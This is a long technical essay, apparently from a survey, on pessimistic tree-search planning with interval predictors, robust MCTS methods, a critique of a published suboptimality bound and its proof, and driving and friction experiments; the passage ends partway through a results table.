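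To extend a node, the planner runs the interval predictor one step further for each available action and takes the lowest reward in each new interval. At the root, which is the measured state, the interval has zero width. The planner computes intervals only for the sequences it tries, so it needs no list of states. Tree search therefore avoids both obstacles that Leurent and colleagues saw in dynamic programming. The number of possible sequences is still large, about 244 million in the driving problem, so the planner has to choose which ones to examine.

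The tree also needs a finite number of branches at each node, but a force or a steering angle can take any value. The 2020 planner therefore chooses from a short list of controllers, each of which turns the current state into a control input, for example by steering towards a target. The best plan built from these controllers may be worse than the best plan with unrestricted controls. A longer list reduces that loss but adds branches.

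A planner can also search for a high pessimistic value without a tree. In 2019, Leurent and colleagues described a method that keeps a set of candidate policies, scores each one over a fixed number of steps and then looks for better ones. They suggested evolutionary strategies for this, because the pessimistic value is hard to differentiate and these strategies need only the scores. They gave no bound on how far the result could be from the best policy, but the tree search they adopted in 2020 has one.

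### Optimistic planning

The tree search is optimistic planning (OPD), which Hren and Munos (2008) designed in *Optimistic planning of deterministic systems* for systems in which a sequence of actions fully determines the rewards. OPD also works here, despite the unknown parameters and disturbances, because the predictor already accounts for every disturbance and every θ in the uncertainty set. The same sequence of actions therefore always produces the same intervals and the same pessimistic rewards.

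The planner is pessimistic about how the system will behave and optimistic about rewards that it has not computed yet. Suppose all rewards are between 0 and 1, and a sequence of h actions has the pessimistic rewards r₀ to rₕ₋₁. The value of the best plan that begins with this sequence lies between two bounds:

lower bound = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁

upper bound = lower bound + γʰ/(1 − γ)

The lower bound assumes that every later reward is 0, and the upper bound assumes that every later reward is 1. (The pessimistic value as defined earlier has one more factor of γ throughout, which does not change the ranking of plans.)

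The search then works as follows:

1. Start with a tree that contains only the root.
2. Find the leaf with the highest upper bound. A leaf is a node that the planner has not extended yet.
3. Expand that leaf by computing the interval, the reward and the two bounds for each action that could come next.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the computing budget runs out.
5. Take the first action of the sequence with the highest lower bound.

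Step 2 uses the upper bound because a high value marks a branch worth examining, though it may only reflect the planner's ignorance of later rewards. Step 5 uses the lower bound because it counts only rewards that the planner has computed. By the theorem in the 2020 paper, the chosen sequence will return at least that much on the real system, even if the planner stopped searching early. Leurent and Maillard (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, call the last step a conservative recommendation rule.

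The upper bound in the 2020 paper on robust control leaves out the discount factors on the rewards already collected. This is almost certainly a slip, because the same paper's formula for several models includes them, as does the version in *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues, 2019).

### A short run

Suppose there are two actions, a and b, and γ = 0.5, so no plan can return more than 2. The unknown remainder γʰ/(1 − γ) is 1 after one action, 0.5 after two and 0.25 after three. The table lists the sequences in the order the planner computes them.

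| Expanded node | New sequence | Reward of its last action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | a | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| root | b | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| a | aa | 0 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| a | ab | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| ab | aba | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| ab | abb | 0.6 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

After the first expansion, a has the higher upper bound, so the planner expands it. The sequence aa earns nothing on its second step, perhaps because its interval touches an obstacle that the predicted state would miss. The planner therefore expands ab, and abb would be next. It has reached depth three with three expansions, while a search that expanded every node above that depth would have needed seven.

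If the budget runs out here, the planner takes action a, because abb has the highest lower bound. A plan that starts with b could still be worth up to 1.30, so a may not be the better first action. But a is worth at least 1.15, so choosing it loses at most 0.15 in value.

The formula as printed, without the discount factors, would give ab an upper bound of 1.70 and abb one of 2.05, which is more than any plan can return. The bound would also rise as a plan got longer, provided its rewards stayed well above zero. The search would then follow one branch deeper and deeper and might never go back to b.

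### How fast the search improves

The regret of the search is the value of the best plan minus the value of the best plan that starts with the recommended action. Hren and Munos proved a bound on it. After n expansions, the regret shrinks at least about as fast as

n^(−log(1/γ) / log κ)

where κ (kappa) measures how many sequences the search has to take seriously. To find κ, count the sequences of length h whose value is within γʰ/(1 − γ) of the best. The planner cannot rule these out on the basis of h rewards, because the remaining rewards could make up the difference. If the count grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each extra step, then κ is 1.5. It is always between 1 and the number of actions.

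At γ = 0.9, the unknown remainder halves with every 6.6 extra steps of depth, and each step multiplies the number of serious candidates by κ. Halving the bound on the regret therefore takes about 14 times the budget if κ is 1.5, and about 9,000 times if κ is 4. If κ were 5, the full number of actions in the driving problem, it would take about 40,000 times. If κ is 1, the regret can fall exponentially with the number of expansions.

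Leurent and Maillard explain that κ tends to be small when one trajectory is best and any departure from it soon looks worse, and large when many mediocre plans earn nearly the same rewards. This is another reason to keep the intervals narrow. If they widen until every box touches an obstacle, all continuations have a pessimistic reward of 0, and beyond that depth the search has no basis for ruling out any sequence.

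OPD also needs the largest possible reward as an input. If the designer sets this limit too high, all the upper bounds are too high and the search spreads over too many branches. Pessimistic rewards make this likely, because they can stay far below a limit that is correct for the real rewards. Bartlett and colleagues describe a search that avoids the problem by ranking sequences only against others of the same length, using the rewards they have collected. With a budget of 100 expansions, it expands at most 9 sequences of length two, 6 of length three, and one of each length from ten to nineteen. It achieves the same rate as OPD, apart from logarithmic factors, without needing the limit.

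### Merging nodes

A tree search can waste work by exploring the same state more than once. A car that changes to the left lane and then speeds up may end up in much the same state as if it had sped up first, but an ordinary tree would explore the future from each copy separately. Leurent and Maillard's graph search keeps one node for each state, so exploring from a state reached by one route also improves the bounds for the other. They prove a regret bound for deterministic systems that is never worse than the bound for OPD, and is better in some problems where trajectories overlap.

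Merging nodes that share a predicted state would be unsafe for pessimistic rewards. If the planner merged the cart's two nodes, both predicted to be at 1 m, and kept the geared move's interval, it would again overstate what two wheel moves guarantee.

The planner can safely merge two nodes if their intervals are the same. The sequences "gears then wheel" and "wheel then gears" both put the cart between 1.8 m and 2.2 m, so one node can represent both. If one sequence has collected more reward, the planner keeps that one. When two intervals are similar but not identical, the planner can replace both with a box that contains them. Because the predictor preserves inclusion, the merged value is still a valid lower bound, but it is looser than the separate ones.

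A state's value can also depend on its depth in the tree. In *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026) merge states only if they occur at the same depth, because a state with two moves left may be worth less than the same state with ten. They found that storing one node per state, whatever its depth, shares more information but can mix values for different numbers of remaining moves. In an interval search with no final step, depth would still matter if the disturbance bounds changed over time, as the 2020 model allows.

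Planners for partly visible systems follow a similar rule. Each node stands for a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system might be in. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) describes a planner that merges nodes with similar beliefs, possibly at different depths. The planner's knowledge of the state has to match for nodes to be merged, and for pessimistic rewards that knowledge is the interval.

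### Several models at once

Boxes represent some kinds of uncertainty poorly. If a car at an intersection may turn left or right, for example, a single box around both possibilities would also cover the road in between. For such cases, Leurent and colleagues use a finite list of models and a modified version of OPD, which they introduced in 2019.

Each node of the modified tree contains one predicted state for every model. When the planner expands a node, it simulates every action under every model. It adds up the discounted rewards separately for each model and uses the lowest total as the sequence's lower bound. The upper bound is again γʰ/(1 − γ) higher. The rest of the search is unchanged.

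The regret bound has the same form as before, but it now limits the distance from the true worst-case value. With enough computation, the planner therefore finds the fixed plan with the best worst-case value over the listed models, not just the best pessimistic value. The computation needed for each expansion grows with the number of models. If three cars could each take three routes, covering every combination would require 27 models and 27 times as many simulations as a single model.

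The planner can combine the two methods by running the interval predictor under each model. Each route then has its own sequence of boxes, which cover the uncertainty about driving style. The planner adds up the pessimistic rewards for each route and only then takes the minimum over routes.

It matters when the planner takes that minimum. Suppose there are two models and the planner chooses between actions a and b. After a, it can continue with c or d. The table gives the total undiscounted reward of each plan.

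| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, then d | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every fixed plan that starts with *a* has a worst-case value of 0, so the planner should choose *b*. To get this answer, it must take the minimum for each complete sequence before comparing them.

If the planner works back up the tree separately for each model and takes the minimum at the end, it gets a different answer. The best continuation of a is c under model 1 and d under model 2, each with a reward of 1. The minimum is therefore 1, so the planner chooses a. But no fixed plan can use c under one model and d under the other. Leurent and colleagues warn against this error in the 2019 paper and give a small counterexample of their own.

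Taking the minimum at each step is too early and so also wrong, but it errs towards caution, as robust dynamic programming does when the model is constant.

The value of 1 for action a would be correct if the planner learned the true model after taking a, because it could then pick c or d to match. This may well happen in practice, since the planner measures the state after each action, and a car that has begun to turn reveals its route. A search over fixed plans leaves this benefit out of the value of a, just as it left out the benefit of the cart learning θ from its first wheel move.

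### Is Monte Carlo tree search suitable?

Leurent and colleagues seem to have contradicted themselves about Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible futures and returns more often to branches that have done well. In 2019, they ruled it out for their finite lists of models, but in a talk on the 2020 paper, they recommended it as a way to maximise the pessimistic value.

The two statements are about different objectives. Methods of this kind usually assign a value to each node based on the values of the nodes below it. This works only if the best way to continue from a node does not depend on the rewards collected before it. With several models, it can depend on them. Suppose that action a in the example had already paid 1 under model 2 and nothing under model 1. Continuing with c would bring both totals to 1, while d would leave the total under model 1 at 0, so c would be better.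 If a had instead paid 1 under model 1 and nothing under model 2, d would be better. (For the same reason, a planner with several models cannot merge two nodes just because their predicted states match. The totals so far matter too.)

The pessimistic value avoids this problem because the planner takes the minimum at each step and then adds up the results, so the rewards already collected change the total but not the best continuation. Once each node has its own interval, planning with pessimistic rewards is an ordinary deterministic problem that a Monte Carlo search can solve.

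A Monte Carlo planner could also handle several models if it kept a separate total reward for each one and scored only complete sequences, just as a game of Go has a result only at the end. Random sampling was therefore not the obstacle in 2019.

UCT, the best-known Monte Carlo tree search method, adds a bonus to branches it has rarely tried. Leurent and Maillard (2019) point out that on some problems the number of samples it needs grows at least doubly exponentially, much worse than trying every sequence in turn. This can happen when the best result lies on a narrow path inside an otherwise poor branch. UCT scores a branch largely by the average of its samples, so the bad results hide the good one. OPD compares bounds on the best plan in each branch, and its regret bound rules out such extreme cases.

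### Choosing the worst case at every node

Other robust tree searches plan feedback policies instead of fixed plans. Their nodes contain states that the planner expects to observe, and an imagined adversary can choose a new worst model at each node, which means the uncertainty set is assumed to be rectangular. The reward then depends only on the state and action (and sometimes the time), so the planner does not need intervals. If the unknown quantity is constant, these methods are too pessimistic, just as robust dynamic programming is.

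*Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) considers an environment that changes slowly. The planner knows the current model exactly and knows a limit on how fast it can change. The paper's algorithm, RATS, builds a tree that alternates between the planner, which picks the action with the highest value, and nature, which picks the worst transition probabilities and reward that the environment could have drifted to by that time.

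Strictly, the models at successive steps should also be close to each other. RATS ignores this constraint because enforcing it would make the search much harder. RATS therefore considers some histories that could not occur, which can make the planner more cautious but not less.

In the RATS experiment, an agent starts between two goals on a grid with holes. The goal on the right is nearer, but the route to it is more dangerous if moves begin to slip. A planner that used only the current model always went right, and RATS always went left. RATS did worse when only the left side became slippery and better when only the right side did. In every case, RATS had the highest average over the worst 5% of runs. It beat even a planner that was given the future changes to the environment, because that planner maximised the average over all runs. But RATS builds the whole tree down to its maximum depth,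 so the computation grows exponentially with depth, and this test used a depth of only six.

A planner can sample possible next states instead of listing them all. *Online Robust Planning Under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2026) presents Robust Sparse Sampling, which draws a fixed number of next states for each action from an approximate model and estimates the worst case from these samples. The method works for continuous states and can come as close as the designer likes to the best worst-case value. It assumes a permanent failure state with no reward, which makes the worst case easier to calculate.

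The guarantee takes a lot of computation. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and transition probabilities that may be wrong by 0.1, guaranteeing a result within 0.3 of the best (out of a maximum return of 10) requires a search depth of 22 and, by the paper's formula, about 1.7 billion samples for each action at each node. Any practical version has to use far fewer samples and give up the formal guarantee. In tests on two standard problems with misspecified models, the method still had fewer catastrophic failures and higher returns than the ordinary version of the same search.

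The way these methods measure model error also limits where they apply. Robust Sparse Sampling uses total variation, which compares probabilities and ignores how far apart two predictions are. For the cart, an uncertainty set that included predictions of exactly 1 m and exactly 0.9 m would therefore include every other prediction. RATS uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart predictions are, so a limit of 0.2 m would cover every θ from 0.8 to 1.2.

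Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, compare three such measures in a robust version of UCT. Their planner samples futures from an approximate model and updates each action's value using the worst distribution within a set distance of the observed frequencies. They prove that the expected error in the estimated value at the root shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. This result applies to a tree of fixed depth, though it looks much better than the figures for OPD. The value the planner converges to also depends on rough estimates of the rewards beyond that depth, obtained by following a simple policy. The proof doesn't establish how the error depends on the depth or on the number of states and actions.

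One test is Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without slipping into a hole. The table gives the percentage of successful runs when the planner assumed a 30% chance of slipping and the real chance was 10%, 30% or 50%.

| Planner | Real chance 10% | Real chance 30% | Real chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Robust, total variation | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Robust, chi-squared | 55 | 35 | 18 |
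| Robust, Wasserstein | 58 | 32 | 20 |

Two of the robust planners did far better than the ordinary planner even in the middle column, where the model was correct. Dam and colleagues suggest that planning for uncertainty encourages more reliable strategies. But if the ordinary planner had found the best policy for the correct model, the others could not have done much better. Its search was probably far from that policy, so the table does not isolate the benefit of guarding against a wrong model.

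The robust update in that method has to consider every state. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) avoids this by using only the states that the search has sampled and bounding the rest. Suppose an action's sampled outcomes have a total probability of at least 90% under every allowed model, and five rewards, each between 0 and 1, are still to come. The unsampled outcomes can then add at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the action's value.

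These bounds hold with certainty for the given uncertainty set, however early the search stops, and they tighten as the search samples more states. Like OPD, the planner follows the action with the highest upper bound. It discards any action whose upper bound falls below another action's lower bound, and it can stop once only one first action remains. In the run with γ = 0.5, this test would not yet have discarded b, because b's upper bound of 1.30 is above a's lower bound of 1.15.

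Massas and Indelman tested their planner on a 16-by-16 Frozen Lake where the real chance of slipping was 5%. Looking 11 steps ahead, it stayed close to the maximum return even when the chance in its model was 50%, while ordinary UCT and the planner of Dam and colleagues did much worse. At 60%, the new planner became too cautious and its return fell as well. The researchers matched the size of the uncertainty set to the model's actual error, which a designer would not normally know. Robust Sparse Sampling was too slow to include at this depth.

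As the number of states grew from a hundred to over a million, the new planner's time per decision stayed at 5 to 6 milliseconds, while that of Dam and colleagues' planner rose from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds.

The search for the best action relies on rectangularity, but Massas and Indelman also derive bounds on the worst-case value of a given policy that hold without it. A designer could use these bounds to check a policy found by another method against a model that stays constant. The calculation still requires minimising over the whole uncertainty set, which can be NP-hard when the set is not rectangular.

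## How far below the true worst case is the pessimistic value?

Tree search can find a plan whose pessimistic value is close to the highest available. That value never exceeds the plan's true worst-case value, but it can be far below it, so the planner may reject a good plan. Leurent and colleagues trace the gap to three approximations: a box replaces the reachable set, the predictor treats the constant θ as if it could vary over time, and the planner takes a separate minimum at each step. They also bound the resulting loss, but under conditions that their experiments do not meet.

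### States that cannot occur

Suppose one motor drives two carts through a differential, the gearing that lets a car's wheels turn at different speeds. The carts start at opposite ends of a 2.3 m track and roll towards each other. One travels θ metres, with θ between 0.8 and 1.2, and the other travels 2 − θ. The differential keeps their total distance at 2 m, so they always stop 0.3 m apart.

The state interval records only that each cart covers between 0.8 m and 1.2 m. It therefore includes the case where both cover 1.2 m, which is more than the track allows. The planner finds a possible collision and gives a safe plan a pessimistic reward of 0.

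The change of coordinates in the driving experiment can make this worse. A square rotated by 45° needs an axis-aligned box with twice its area, so converting the bounds back can add states that the system cannot reach.

### Errors that should cancel

In the example of the cart with a reversible wheel, letting θ vary made the predictor allow for an error of 0.4 m either way after one move forward and one back, although the cart always returns to its start. If a wall stands 0.3 m behind the start, this safe plan appears to risk a collision. Each further round trip adds 0.4 m at both ends, so after five trips the predicted interval extends 2 m either side of the start.

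Letting θ vary does not lower the pessimistic value below the true worst case when every move pushes the error in the same direction, as two forward wheel moves do. The gap is largest for plans that undo their earlier motion.

### Separate minima

Suppose the cart makes two forward wheel moves. It earns 1 after the first if it is at 1 m or less, and another 1 after the second if it is at 2 m or more. The cart therefore earns the first reward if θ is at most 1 and the second if θ is at least 1, so the return is never below 1. But the lowest possible reward at each step is 0, which makes the pessimistic value 0. The entire gap comes from taking the minimum separately at each step, as in the earlier example of an adversary who could switch models between rewards.

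Taking separate minima only lowers the total. It cannot by itself cause a false collision alarm, because the planner already checks for collisions one step at a time. The box and the varying θ can both cause false alarms.

### Splitting the range of θ

The planner's method for several models can remedy all three losses. The designer cuts the range of θ into pieces, treats each piece as a separate model and takes the minimum over pieces only after adding up the rewards.

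Splitting the range at θ = 1 is enough for all three examples. The two carts on the shared track then cover at most 2.2 m in either half. The round trip gives an interval from −0.2 m to 0.2 m, which is clear of the wall. In the last example, each half guarantees one of the two rewards, so the value rises from 0 to 1.

Splitting one unknown's range in half doubles the work, so doing this for all 50 unknowns in the ten-vehicle driving model would multiply the work by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Splitting is therefore practical only for the few unknowns that matter most.

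### Tighter reachable sets

Better shapes can also reduce the excess. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. The two carts' positions form a zonotope with centre (1, 1) and a single generator (0.2, −0.2), which excludes the impossible collision. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses zonotopes to predict where robots can go, partly because a linear map turns one zonotope into another, and the computer can find the new one exactly by mapping only the centre and the generators. Leurent chose intervals instead because they are simpler to program and faster to compute.

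Zonotopes require more computation as the prediction goes on, because new disturbances add generators. The program must repeatedly replace the set with a simpler one that contains it, which brings back some of the excess. In *RAZeR*, Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026) choose a method for each simplification, using a rule that accounts for how the system will transform the set next. On standard nonlinear test problems, this gave tighter sets than using one method throughout, with negligible extra computation.

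A polynomial zonotope can include products of coefficients and use the same coefficient in several places, so it can keep track of a constant θ. If the cart's θ is 1 + 0.2α, with α between −1 and 1, its position after the forward move is also 1 + 0.2α. Subtracting the same expression for the move back leaves exactly 0. Friction requires products such as α² because it multiplies θ by a speed that already depends on θ. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses such sets to check safety requirements for systems with learned components. With tighter sets, the same method can prove more of these requirements instead of leaving them undecided.

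How much a planner would gain depends on how loose its sets were to begin with. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) compares two predictions of how far a small model car could travel in a given direction within 1.65 seconds. The car's dynamics are constant but uncertain by 10% to 18%. One prediction is a standard enclosure of everything the car could do under any allowed model. The other uses a single allowed model, chosen to reach far in that direction.

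The true worst case must lie between the two. In the five directions they reported, the single model's reach was at most 4.8%, and less than 9 cm, below the enclosure's. The enclosure was therefore close to exact in those directions, at least over this short horizon. The result does not carry over to the interval predictor, which uses boxes.

Das and Ornik mainly wanted speed. Their method took 0.154 seconds for one direction, against 0.457 seconds for the full enclosure, and it remains faster for up to two directions. But another allowed model might reach slightly farther than the one they select, so a planner that used their faster prediction would lose the guarantee that its pessimistic value is a lower bound.

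Other drivers' intentions can also be constant but unknown. *Over-Approximating Minimizer Sets of Constrained Convex Programs with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) models another agent as minimising a cost function with an unknown parameter. It treats the steps of an optimisation algorithm as a dynamical system with a fixed parameter, then computes that system's reachable set to enclose every plan the agent might choose. In simulations, the enclosures were tighter than those from sensitivity-based methods.

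### The suboptimality bound

Leurent and colleagues did not measure the effect of each approximation separately. Instead, they bounded the total loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem gives

V(best plan) − pessimistic value of chosen plan ≤ Δ_ω + O(β²/g) + O(K^(−log(1/γ) / log κ))

Here V is the true value, g is the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix G, K is the number of nodes the search expands, and O(z) means at most a constant times z. Since the pessimistic value never exceeds the true value, the same bound limits how much return the planner loses by following its chosen plan instead of the best plan that uses its short list of controllers.

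The first term, Δ_ω, is the loss from preparing for the worst disturbance, and it never vanishes, even with more data or computation. The middle term is the estimation error, which shrinks as the data narrow the confidence ellipsoid. The last term is the planning error, which shrinks as the search expands more nodes.

A small example shows the size of Δ_ω. The system is x′ = −θx + ω, with ω between −0.05 and 0.05, and the planner knows that θ is exactly 1.5. The state starts at the goal, x = 0. The reward is 1/(1 + |x|), the planner scores one step per unit of time, and γ = 0.9. If the real disturbance is zero, the return is 9. The planner still has to allow for a drift of up to 0.033 either way, so the pessimistic value is 8.72. The loss is 0.28, while the paper's formula for Δ_ω gives 0.85 even with the most favourable constants.

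None of this loss comes from the three approximations. A constant disturbance of 0.05 would produce the lowest reward at every step, so the pessimistic value equals the worst-case value. The theorem bounds the gap between the pessimistic value and the true value, and much of that gap can come from worst-case planning itself. The bound therefore also limits how far the pessimistic value is below the worst-case value, but it may be much larger than that distance.

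### An error in the proof

The proof starts with the width of the state interval. If the system is stable enough, the width at every step is at most

(C₀ + O(β²/g)) × (largest range of the disturbance so far)

where C₀ is a constant. The next step assumes that the reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two states. The true state and the worst state are both in the box, so their rewards differ by at most L times its width. Adding up these differences with the usual discount gives Δ_ω and the estimation error. The known bound for the tree search supplies the planning error.

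The formula for the width cannot be right in general, because it gives a width of zero whenever there is no disturbance, even if θ is unknown. In the earlier example of a body pushed for two seconds, the system was stable and had no disturbance, but the interval for its speed was 0.125 wide.

The mistake is in the term of the width equation that represents uncertainty about θ. This term grows with the interval's distance from zero, but the proof in effect replaces that distance with twice the interval's width. The replacement is valid if the interval contains zero. However, an interval that has just started at x = 1 has no width, and uncertainty about θ still widens it. The proof therefore works for keeping a system near zero, but Leurent and colleagues wanted to go beyond that kind of task.

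A weaker version of the result still holds. If the system is stable and the planned states stay within fixed limits, the uncertainty about θ adds a width proportional to β/√g, so the estimation error is O(β/√g) instead of O(β²/g). The error still vanishes if the data keep improving the estimate, but more slowly. In the earlier example of learning a friction coefficient, going from 10 to 100 observations narrowed the range of θ by a factor of three. The corrected term shrinks by the same factor, whereas the printed term would shrink by a factor of nine.

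### Collisions and stability

The Lipschitz condition fails in both of the paper's experiments because the reward drops to 0 as soon as a collision occurs. A narrow interval therefore no longer ensures a small loss. If a plan passes 2 cm from an obstacle and the interval extends 3 cm either way, the pessimistic reward is 0, although the real reward may be close to 1. If better data reduce the 3 cm to 1 cm, the pessimistic reward jumps back to its full value. But if the 3 cm comes entirely from disturbances, more data can't reduce it, and the pessimistic reward stays at 0.

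Smoothing the reward would satisfy the condition without making the bound useful. If the reward fell from 1 to 0 over the last 10 cm before an obstacle, L would be 10 per metre. For any box at least 10 cm wide, the bound would then allow a loss of 1, the entire reward for that step.

The stability condition requires errors in the estimated system to die out over time. It applies to the matrix A(θ̂), which the algorithm produces as it runs, so a designer cannot check the condition in advance. Leurent and colleagues suggest a stricter but easier test, which checks whether the whole uncertainty set has entered a region where every matrix is stable enough.

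No amount of data would make the friction experiment pass either test. Friction reduces an error in speed, but nothing reduces an error in position, so two eigenvalues of the matrix are zero whatever the friction coefficients are. If the interval for speed keeps a constant width, the interval for position widens steadily. Discounting keeps the total loss finite, but the bound is much weaker. With γ = 0.9, a constant width w contributes at most 9Lw, while a width that grows by w at each step contributes up to 90Lw. The loss cannot exceed 9 anyway, because rewards are between 0 and 1.

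### Persistent excitation

Whether the estimation error vanishes depends on what the planner observes. A corollary to the theorem assumes persistent excitation, meaning that the data keep providing information about every unknown parameter. G then grows in proportion to the number of observations N, while β² grows only like log N. The estimation error as printed becomes O(log(N^(d/2)/δ)/N), where d is the number of unknowns, and the corrected error is its square root. Persistent excitation also brings the estimated matrix close to the true one, so the corollary needs to assume stability only for the true system.

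Observing a body at rest gives no information about its friction. In the friction experiment, observing a body move along one axis also gives no information about friction along the other.

As printed, the condition requires each observation to be informative about every parameter. This is impossible with ten other vehicles, because one observation has 44 components and there are 50 unknowns. The usual definition requires only that a run of consecutive observations together be informative about every parameter, which is enough to make G grow at the required rate.

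Even the usual condition is hard to meet in traffic because, as Leurent notes, the other vehicles would have to keep changing lanes or braking behind another vehicle. He concedes in his thesis that the theorem's assumptions "do not hold even in our simple simulations", citing the lack of excitation and the discontinuous reward.

A pessimistic planner does not deliberately explore, and its caution can preserve the uncertainty that causes it. Suppose the planner does not know how hard the driver behind will brake if its car cuts in. The interval for that driver is wide, so cutting in has a low pessimistic value and the planner stays in its lane. It therefore never observes how the driver would have reacted.

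A lack of excitation affects the planner's performance but not its safety guarantee, because the confidence ellipsoid contains θ with the stated probability however uninformative the data are. Some other methods' safety guarantees do depend on excitation. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) describes a method that learns reachable sets from noisy data without a known model. The proof that these sets contain every reachable state assumes that the data are persistently exciting and that the initial set of models contains the true one.

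### The reviewers' objections

In the version of Leurent and colleagues' paper submitted to NeurIPS, the main theorem assumed persistent excitation. One of the four reviewers objected that this limited its significance, since such an analysis is usually meant to show that the system's inputs will produce informative data. The researchers moved the assumption to the corollary and left the theorem's estimation error in terms of the data actually collected. The reviewer accepted this and noted that the assumption is common in classical control. The change made the theorem more general, but it did not show that a pessimistic planner will collect informative data.

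The same reviewer pointed out that the planner looks only a finite number of steps ahead, while the theorem concerns a return over infinitely many steps, and asked whether the bound needed another term. The published bound includes the planning error, which covers the rewards beyond the depth of the search. This error can be large. In the friction experiment, the planner had four actions and expanded 100 nodes. If the search had to examine all sequences evenly, that budget would guarantee a result only within 0.9⁴/(1 − 0.9), or about 6.6, of the best, when no return can exceed 10. A search that can rule out poor branches early does better.

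Another objection was that the submitted paper argued only that the disturbance would probably stay within its bounds at a series of separate moments, while the interval predictor needs the bounds to hold continuously. The published version assumes that they do. The reviewer found this acceptable because robust planning methods often make the same assumption.

The reviewer also questioned the word "regret", which in online learning usually means the loss accumulated over a whole run. The theorem instead bounds the loss from a plan chosen after a given number of observations, and the published paper calls this loss suboptimality.

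The reviewer thought the changes were almost large enough to require another round of review but supported the paper. The meta-reviewer recommended accepting Leurent and colleagues' paper and said their response had cleared up the remaining uncertainties. None of the reviews mentions the error in the bound on the interval's width.

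## What did the experiments show about safety and performance?

Leurent and colleagues' tasks do not meet the conditions for the suboptimality bound, so only tests can show how much return the pessimistic planner loses in practice. The researchers ran two simulated tasks for the 2020 paper and two versions of a roundabout for the 2019 paper. In the 2020 tests, the pessimistic planner had no collisions. Its average return was lower than that of nominal planners with good models but higher than that of those with poor models.

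### Obstacles and unknown friction

In the first 2020 task, a body has to reach a goal without touching obstacles while the planner learns the two friction coefficients. Leurent and colleagues ran each planner 100 times with different random seeds, using γ = 0.9 and a budget of 100 node expansions. Random disturbances between −0.1 and 0.1 acted on the system, and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

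The nominal planner estimates the friction in the same way as the pessimistic planner but treats the estimate as exact, so any difference in their results comes from the pessimism. The oracle knows the true friction. A deep Q-network (DQN) has no model and uses a neural network to learn, by trial and error, what return to expect from each action.

| Planner | Collisions | Lowest return | Mean return |
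|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0% | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| Nominal | 4% | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| DQN, after training | 6% | 1.7 | 12.3 |

Pessimism lowered the mean return by 0.8, or about 6%, and raised the lowest return from 2.8 to 10.4. (Discounted returns could not exceed 10 here, so these figures are probably plain sums of rewards. The planner maximises the discounted sum, which is not quite the same thing.)

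The DQN had about 900 collisions during its 3,000 training episodes, and the researchers wanted to avoid learning through collisions. It still crashed in 6% of the test runs. The comparison is uneven because the other planners had information about how the body moves and the DQN did not.

Leurent and colleagues also measured how the planners improved with data. At each state in a run, they compared the return the planner collected from then on with that of an oracle with a large computing budget. The pessimistic planner's average shortfall shrank as observations accumulated, even though the suboptimality bound does not apply to this task. The nominal planner had a smaller shortfall on average but a larger one in its worst runs.

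### An intersection with unknown routes

In the second task, a car crosses an intersection that has no traffic lights. It follows a fixed path and can only speed up, slow down or keep its speed. At each step, the car receives a reward of 1 at full speed, 0 in a collision and 0.5 otherwise. The pessimistic planner does not know the other cars' routes or driving styles.

Leurent and colleagues compared the robust planner with two nominal planners. One was given every car's true route. The other estimated each car's route by picking the one that best fitted its motion so far.

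| Planner | Collisions | Lowest return | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0% | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Nominal, knows the routes | 4% | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Nominal, guesses the routes | 33% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| DQN, after training | 3% | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The planner that guesses the routes is the fairer comparison, because a real car cannot know where the others are going. Compared with that planner, the pessimistic one prevented a collision in one of every three runs and raised the mean return by 0.7. Yet Leurent and colleagues write in the caption to these results that the pessimistic planner did worse than the nominal one on average in both tasks. At the intersection, it did worse only than the nominal planner that knew the routes.

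The DQN had about 1,060 collisions in 3,000 training episodes here, and its mean return was the lowest of all.

The return only roughly measures how cautiously the car drove, because a car standing at the junction earns 0.5 per step, the same as a car driving slightly below full speed. In their talk, Leurent and colleagues describe the pessimistic car as fairly careful in heavy traffic, where it waits until the intersection is clear. The table does not show how long it waited.

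### The 2019 roundabout

In the earlier paper, Leurent and colleagues tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately, with 100 episodes for each. In one test, they gave the planner the other cars' driving styles but not their routes, and it searched over a list of models. In the other, they gave it the routes but not the driving styles, and it used state intervals. The nominal planner drew one model at random from the uncertainty set and planned as if that model were correct.

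| Unknown | Planner | Lowest return | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Oracle | 9.83 | 10.84 | 0.16 |
| Routes | Nominal | 2.09 | 8.85 | 3.53 |
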